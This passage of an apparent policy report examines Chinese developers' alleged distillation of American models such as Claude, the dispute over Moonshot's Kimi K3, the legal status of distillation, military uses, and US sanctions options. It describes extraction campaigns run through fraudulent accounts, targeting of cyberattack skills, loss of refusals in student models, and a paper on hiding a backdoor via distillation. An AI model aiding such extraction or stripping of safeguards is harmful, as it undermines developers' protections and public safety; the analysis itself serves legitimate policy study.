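| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, September count | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Text used to train the base model for V3 | 14.8 trillion |

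Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a "negligible" effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had collected it without much of the company knowing. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but still would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in those companies' abilities.

CNAS uses the same estimate to argue the opposite, writing that even a third of the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The exchanges were also so unevenly distributed that DeepSeek itself would have collected less than R1's fine-tuning data.

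Lambert may have assumed too many tokens per exchange, because R1's training samples averaged only 5,355 tokens and a single step by a coding agent is often shorter. But he wrote before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer. Even at a tenth of his rate, Alibaba's exchanges would total at least 150 billion tokens, which makes it harder to argue that the volumes are modest.

Other objections concern how useful the answers are. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use them to give a model a start in reasoning, and that the big improvements come afterward, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an experimental version of R1 that a model can learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models'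 answers, thinks Chinese developers do so because paying human experts is slow and expensive. If they lost access to American models, they could hire experts in China.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that a cutoff would be "a temporary setback" for some developers and would most hurt independent ones that lack a large technology company's data. That may be right about who needs distillation most, but the largest user on Anthropic's list is Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data and evidently still found Claude's answers worth collecting.

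Beren's distinction between distillation and reinforcement learning is also less clear than he suggests, because a developer can use an American model to grade the student model's attempts. Lambert returned to this point in the summer in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, where he says such grading is messy and a model like Fable is too expensive for it. He expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, but he thinks it remains very useful when a model enters a new field. For example, American models are far ahead on a benchmark of research physics, and a first set of their answers could get a Chinese model started.

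The most careful attempt at a number is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could make up the difference. It looked at three cases:

- Students distilled from R1 matched models that had needed several times more computing on science questions, and far more than that on mathematics.
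- Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat comparable open models with a sixth of their training tokens. That makes six an upper limit for what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer weights than the models it distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

From this, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a developer get several times more out of its computing power, but not ten times more. If the factor were three, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power would perform as if it had 30%, which would help it greatly but still leave it well behind. Epoch AI also credits Chinese developers with important inventions, including GRPO, the method of comparing grouped answers that DeepSeek invented and used to train R1.

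The agencies and their critics may disagree less than it seems, because distillation could account for much of the progress Chinese developers have made in catching up despite limited chips and still be a small part of the work of building their models.

### Moonshot's defense of Kimi K3

The dispute escalated in July 2026 over Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that performed nearly as well as the best American models. On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

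Moonshot had rejected similar rumors the day before. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told Chinese reporters that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture, according to Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. He said that a new training algorithm gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as older methods get from 40 trillion, and that a change in how the model passes information between its layers makes it 25% more efficient to run. Li also reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who attacked K3 for undercutting the returns on frontier models, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

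Huang's answer is relevant but incomplete. A better architecture helps a model learn more from its training data, whatever the source. Moonshot could have invented everything he listed and also trained K3 on millions of Claude's answers.

Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that to draw on Fable 5, Moonshot would have had to train "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 became publicly available on July 1, and K3 appeared about two weeks later. Lambert, who has no stake in Moonshot, also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have influenced K3.

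The three agencies nevertheless repeated the claim in September. They may know of earlier access to Fable, or of a last round of fine-tuning in those two weeks, but they haven't said so. The timing is a good defense only against the charge about Fable. In February, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models to Moonshot, which could have used them to train K3.

### Why the share is so hard to measure

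To measure what a developer gained from distillation, researchers would have to train its model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a spy with a complete list of the training data would not know how good the model would have been without the distilled data.

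Test scores don't establish how much distillation contributed either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and mathematics and do worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because skills are easy to copy when tasks have checkable answers. But developers with few chips would also concentrate on the skills customers pay for, which would produce the same pattern.

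Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which strongly favors sanctions, also accepts that the gain from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside". The gain probably depends on which skill the developer wants and how well its engineers can use the data.

Some people think Chinese models' own answers show that they derive from American ones. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which a team led by Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers used trick prompts to get models to reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Lambert thinks such answers come from fine-tuning on another model's output, since the model being trained learns to reproduce phrases that appear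 often in it.

But a model can learn the same phrases from the open web, where people have posted enormous numbers of chatbot answers. In their paper on R1, Guo and colleagues wrote that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not added them intentionally. A Chinese model can also pick up an American model's habits by training on the output of another Chinese model that was distilled from the American one. A model that calls itself Claude has therefore been trained on some of Claude's text, but that doesn't show how much, who collected it or whether it improved the model.

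Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, Cheung reports. Such watermarks would be strong evidence that a Chinese model was trained on the outputs of American models, but not of how the developer got those outputs, because text copied to a website can keep its watermark.

American models can also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American developer, trained its Inkling model partly on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi learned from Claude, then Inkling indirectly did too.

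### Whether unauthorized distillation is theft

The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's April accusations "pure slander" and said China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. After the accusation against Moonshot in July, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Chinese officials have also accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said American companies do much the same thing.

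Chinese officials were more flexible in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with them in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reports. They made no concrete commitments.

American officials speak as if that were obvious. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "a heist". Kratsios wrote of "stealing proprietary U.S. technology" in a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The law is less clear than either of them:

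- **Contract.** This is the firmest ground, and the one on which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all relied, as Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. But a breach of contract is a private matter, and an American company would struggle to enforce its terms against a developer in China.
- **Copyright.** Several of the experts Shen quotes object that no one holds a copyright in a model's output. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung summarizes, adds that copyright protects the way something is expressed, whereas distillation copies what a model can do.
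- **Trade secrets.** Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether a collection of model outputs can be a trade secret. A company would probably have a better case for hidden reasoning traces than for answers it sells to the public.
- **Fraud and computer crime.** CNAS thinks that using false credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Just Security also considers that act a more direct fit than trade-secret law. Both theories are about how the distiller got in, and neither makes it a crime to train a model on the answers.

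In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) urged Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that breaches a company's terms, which suggests he did not think existing law clearly covered it. Han, by contrast, proposes a Chinese law that would let developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign company objected.

The moral argument against the American companies is that they built their models from other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). When Anthropic published its February report, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

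Just Security replies that the two cases differ because the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions, and because copyright holders can sue American companies in American courts. The point about courts is good, since the authors did sue and got a settlement. The point about fraudulent accounts is weaker, because downloading from a pirate library also avoids paying. Chinese developers or their resellers did pay for many of the answers, although often at a discount and under a false name.

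Beren goes further and sees no real difference in kind between American companies distilling from human experts and Chinese companies distilling from American models. But the experts agreed to the work and were paid for it, while Anthropic explicitly refused permission.

The companies' ban also applies in the United States. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers there worried about it for years, but he knows of no action against any of them. The companies are therefore enforcing a general rule mainly against Chinese competitors, though the difference in scale may explain this.

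Just Security's main answer is that none of this affects the government's own interest in keeping American AI capabilities out of the Chinese military. Washington could have good reason to act even if the American companies had no right to complain.

### Military use and lost safeguards

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation from the summer, is the most direct evidence for that argument. It draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, had analyzed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

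In one of the papers, researchers from military unit 96941 wanted a tool to summarize code on closed networks, where they couldn't use a foreign model. They had GPT-3.5 write code summaries and trained a Chinese model to imitate those summaries. AsiaOne describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the forces that operate China's missiles. In another project, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

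Some of the examples don't support the claim about American models. One project shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and another ran a target-recognition model on equipment for simulated naval operations. AsiaOne doesn't name an American teacher model in either case. These researchers may have distilled their own models, as engineers with limited hardware often do. Cheung himself notes that most research on surveillance and policing appears to distill Chinese models.

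One of his examples of concealment also doesn't support his claim. He cites a paper on reducing "anomalous features" as evidence that Chinese researchers want to hide distillation attacks, but its title and his own footnote indicate that it is about using distillation to hide a backdoor in a model that several parties train together.

The American models in the confirmed cases are old and weak by current standards. Cheung attributes this to the year or two that Chinese journals take to publish, and concludes that the papers show only the minimum of what the military can do. That is plausible, but the Chinese military can now download Chinese models much better than GPT-3.5, so it has less reason to distill American ones itself.

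The Chinese military is more likely to benefit from distillation through those commercial models. Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS says the unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on such a system. Russian developers have also adapted Qwen and DeepSeek models for the war in Ukraine, according to a CSIS analysis cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. SCSP finds documented government use or research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

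No one has publicly traced a particular ability from an American model through a Chinese one into a military system. SCSP says its diagram of this route shows the general mechanism, not what happened with every model. The argument therefore depends again on how much the commercial models gained from American answers. If DeepSeek would have been nearly as good without them, the Chinese army would have had nearly the same tool.

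Distillation adds to the danger from weak safeguards mainly by making capable open-weight models available sooner. Most experiments support the claim that a student model loses its teacher's refusals, and according to Just Security, open-weight releases of such models could help attackers with cyber operations or with chemical and biological weapons. But a Chinese developer that trained an equally capable model without American help could release it with equally weak safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

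Distillation could quickly improve a single dangerous skill, even if it contributes little to a model's general performance. Epoch AI finds that the savings from distillation are much larger for narrow abilities than for broad ones, and Lambert considers it most useful when a model is new to a field. The obvious example is skill in cyberattacks, which Anthropic says Zhipu set out to extract before releasing GLM 5.3. CNAS warns that Chinese models with the abilities of Claude Mythos would help hacking groups like Volt Typhoon, which has already gained access to critical American infrastructure.

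## Penalties, export controls and China's response

NSPM-11 may make American models harder to distill, but it doesn't penalize the companies accused of distilling them. The government has two main ways to do that, neither of which needs a new law. It can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, or it can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze the company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Kratsios promised in April to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but no agency appears to have penalized a company for distillation by early December. In October, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, was still calling for action in *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026).

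### The Model Theft bill

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15. It would not make distillation a crime. Instead, officials would have to investigate it, name those responsible and consider penalties:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department and other agencies determine which foreign entities have distilled closed American models without permission, and which supply the false accounts. They also look for help from foreign governments and assess the damage.
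2. Within 210 days, Commerce reports the findings to Congress. It then sends yearly updates for three years.
3. Commerce publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who carried out or directed attacks in the past year.
4. Also within 210 days, the committee of agencies that decides on the Entity List votes on whether to add attackers, resellers and companies they own at least half of.
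5. The president may block the property of attackers and resellers under IEEPA, but doesn't have to.

The bill originally put the State Department in charge of the assessment and the list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave both jobs to Commerce before approving the bill 43 to 0, IAPS reports. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

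The bill defines a "model extraction attack" broadly. Training a model on a closed American model's answers counts if the developer evades access controls, uses false credentials, or merely breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the developer's purpose from the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, or the timing of another model's development. The definition covers foreigners from any country, so a French startup that trained on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms could face the same penalties as Alibaba. The definition probably doesn't cover a developer that only buys conversation logs, since it refers to "querying" the model.

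Critics quoted in the Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) object that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That seems sensible and would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described. The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, because officials might otherwise rely on what American AI companies tell them. They ask for explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

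The required Entity List vote is much narrower than the definition because it covers only attacks that take place after the assessment. If Trump signed the bill on the last day of 2026 and officials used all the time allowed, they would finish the assessment on June 29, 2027 and vote by July 29, so the vote would cover about 30 days of attacks. Just Security describes the vote as covering everyone the process identifies. That may be what the sponsors intended, but Huizenga kept the narrower wording when he refiled the text in June. The committee could still list earlier attackers under its existing powers.

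The September advisory dates the alleged distillation by MiniMax and StepFun to late 2025 and early 2026. If officials counted back one year from June 29, 2027, the public list would also omit both companies unless the alleged activity had continued. The president's power to block property has no such time limit.

IAPS supports the bill but wants to amend it. Its changes would let Commerce share companies' confidential reports with other agencies, which need them to decide on sanctions, and would continue the yearly updates for at least five years instead of three. IAPS also wants officials to study the legal barriers that keep AI companies from sharing information.

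Two of its other proposals would have larger effects. One would bar federal agencies from using any model made by an "entity of concern", with exceptions for national security and research. The bill applies that term to every company based in China, so the ban would cover all Chinese models, including those whose developers never distilled an American one. The other would treat attackers as having taken part in trade secret theft, which would help the government impose sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. Just Security advises against starting with that law because it is unclear whether model outputs are trade secrets. Congress could remove much of that doubt by adopting the amendment.

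### The bill's chances in Congress

The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress reliably passes. Huizenga filed the text for this purpose in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A coalition of advocacy groups backed the bill's penalties in FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), writing that the penalties should make attacks "cost more than they yield".

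It apparently did not reach the House floor as an amendment. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, has only one entry under Huizenga's name, which concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House passed its defense bill in July, mostly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). As of mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

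A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Model Theft bill. As of early December, the bill does not appear to have become law or been added to the defense bill. The unanimous committee vote does not guarantee either outcome. The GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, was dropped from the previous year's defense bill during final negotiations, MeriTalk reported.

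### What an Entity List entry would do

Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would mainly cut it off from legal purchases of American chips. Exporters would need licenses to sell to it, and Commerce could announce that it would normally refuse them. In January 2026 the administration stopped presuming denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers and began reviewing them case by case, but a listed company would lose this chance to buy the chip.

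The legal standard is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security argues that the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard.

Being on the Entity List doesn't stop a company from distilling, because the list restricts exports to the company but doesn't block the ways distillers get a model's answers. Commerce listed Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu was distilling Claude about a year and a half later. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and still bought logs of Claude's conversations.

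Listed companies can also get around the restrictions on chips. Just Security describes developers that rent American chips through intermediaries or carry their training data to data centers in Southeast Asia. Others have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule to extend restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

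### What a blocking order would do

A blocking order reaches much further. It freezes any of the company's property that is in the United States or held by an American, and it bars Americans from doing business with the company. The same restrictions automatically apply to any business the company owns at least half of. An American who willfully violates the order can go to prison for up to 20 years.

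Alibaba would have far more to lose than DeepSeek. It has a stock listing in New York, foreign customers and a large cloud business, all of which involve American investors, banks or suppliers. DeepSeek probably has little American property to freeze, though it would lose American customers and its place in American app stores. The threat would therefore be strongest against Alibaba, which has the largest reported distillation campaign, but carrying it out would also hurt the most Americans.

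| | Entity List entry | Blocking order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Loses legal access to American chips without a license; can still serve American users | Also loses American customers, suppliers and app stores |
| Alibaba | Loses the same access to chips, including for its cloud business; keeps its New York listing | Also loses its American assets, investors and most dollar payments |
| US firm that hosts Chinese models | Must check whether its customers are listed companies or fronts for them | Must end paid arrangements with the developer; unclear whether it can keep offering the weights |
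| US firm that builds on Chinese models | Little changes | Must stop paying the developer; unclear whether it can keep using weights it has downloaded |

The last two rows matter because American companies now depend on these models. Newsday reports that Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in the spring that it had based its newest product on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would hardly affect Anysphere, because the list controls what Americans send to a company, not what they get from it.

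A blocking order would be riskier for Anysphere. Because Moonshot owns the model and licenses it, the government could treat the license as property in which a blocked company has an interest. Just Security says this would raise "hard questions" for American firms but doesn't answer them. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Anysphere could argue that published weights qualify, but it would be taking a large legal risk.

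Industry groups have mainly complained about compliance costs for cloud providers. A provider would have to find out whether a customer in Singapore belongs to Alibaba or is renting chips on its behalf, and distillers work hard to hide such ties. Just Security accepts the complaint as legitimate and recommends giving companies time to wind down contracts and issuing general licenses, which permit a class of transactions without individual applications. A general license for models that companies have already downloaded would solve most of Anysphere's problem, but it would leave Moonshot's influence in the American market largely intact.

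### Phased escalation

In March, before the bill existed, Just Security proposed raising the pressure in three phases:

- Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety.
- Trump would then declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of frontier AI. He would forbid American cloud companies to supply the three with computing for training, and would block the property of resellers and of individual executives and engineers involved in distillation. Other designations would limit American investment in the developers and Pentagon purchases from them.
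- If the campaigns continued, he would block the developers themselves and threaten foreign cloud providers and chip smugglers with the same treatment.

The argument for going slowly is that full blocking would provoke China and leave Washington with few further threats to make. At each phase, the government would state what a developer must do to get relief, such as ending its distillation campaigns and dismantling its account networks.

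Such promises would be hard to verify. A developer could close its false accounts and buy conversation logs instead, and the American companies normally wouldn't notice. A phased plan would also be too slow to interrupt a campaign that is already running. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected millions of answers within two weeks in July, while officials would probably need months to prepare each phase. The plan could still change what a developer does over several years.

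### Chips as the stronger lever

Uren expects Chinese developers to get around the measures in NSTM-4 because AI is so important to them. He thinks export controls on chips are Washington's most effective tool, and he points to DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April. DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release. V4 handles only text, which a Chinese technology blogger attributed to shortages of computing power and money. DeepSeek says V4 is about three to six months behind the best models.

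V4 is also evidence that chips are getting past the controls. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained it in China on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which American companies may not sell there. The controls still make a large difference. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China had 14%.

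Chip controls are a poor way to deter distillation because they apply to Chinese developers whether or not they distill. A shortage of chips also gives developers more reason to take answers from American models. The controls can still limit how much developers get out of those answers.

General export controls also partly weaken the Entity List as a threat. Listing Moonshot is a stronger threat if the company can otherwise buy H200s. If Congress banned all H200 sales to China, listing would take little more away. Using chips as a reward for good conduct therefore means giving up some of the benefit of denying them to everyone in China.

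IAPS proposes a middle option in which Commerce would weigh the risk of distillation whenever it sets policy on chips and chipmaking equipment. That would give officials discretion, but developers would know less about what conduct would lead to their supply being cut off.

Congress may tighten the general controls first. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include three chip proposals. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, the MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Opponents were still fighting such additions in November. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress could protect American technology without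 harming the chip industry.

### Diplomacy and the threat of countermeasures

The government's first step toward Beijing was a diplomatic protest. On April 24, the day after Kratsios signed NSTM-4, the State Department told its embassies to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their host governments. The cable, which Uren quotes from a Reuters report, also mentioned a formal message to Beijing. The embassies' talks with host governments may matter more than that message, because many resellers operate through other countries.

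Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Newsday that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before his May summit with Xi Jinping. But that can't explain why the US imposed no penalties in the six months after the summit.

The trade truce is a more lasting reason for restraint. Commerce had already suspended its rule on subsidiaries to preserve the truce, so adding several of China's best-known AI companies to the Entity List could endanger it.

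Martindale reported on September 18 that China had also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. As of early December, China did not appear to have taken any specifically over distillation. But Washington had not imposed the penalties that would test the threat, so the lack of countermeasures is little evidence of how serious it was.

China would achieve little by retaliating against OpenAI or Anthropic, because they already refuse customers in China. Just Security expects China to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. AI companies would benefit from sanctions on their competitors, while carmakers and arms manufacturers would suffer much of the harm. Just Security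 recommends preparing for this before each phase and tying every penalty to documented conduct, so that Beijing is less likely to see it as an attack on Chinese AI in general.

### Models that are already public

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". No penalty can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone who has K3 can keep it, copy it and train it further. If K3 contains abilities taken from Claude, those abilities will remain available even if Moonshot goes out of business.

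Extracted abilities can also spread to developers that never accessed an American model. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which found that other Chinese developers pick up these abilities from a few companies' open-weight releases and published techniques. Penalties against named companies can't easily reach this second round of copying. A developer that trains on K3's answers with Moonshot's permission has not attacked an American model under the bill's definition, even if much of what it learns came from Claude.

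A blocking order could reduce the use of such models in the United States, because cautious companies would stop hosting them or building on them. It would do little elsewhere, since copies are on servers in many countries. Penalties are more likely to influence the next release, which matters because models go out of date within months. A developer that expects to lose access to chips or its New York listing may decide not to distill Claude again.

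Chip controls can indirectly limit the use of a released model, because its users need hardware to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights to half a byte each lowers the minimum to 10 chips. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs many thousands of chips, so a shortage would limit its business. But an army or intelligence agency could probably get the 10 chips needed to run a copy for its own analysts.
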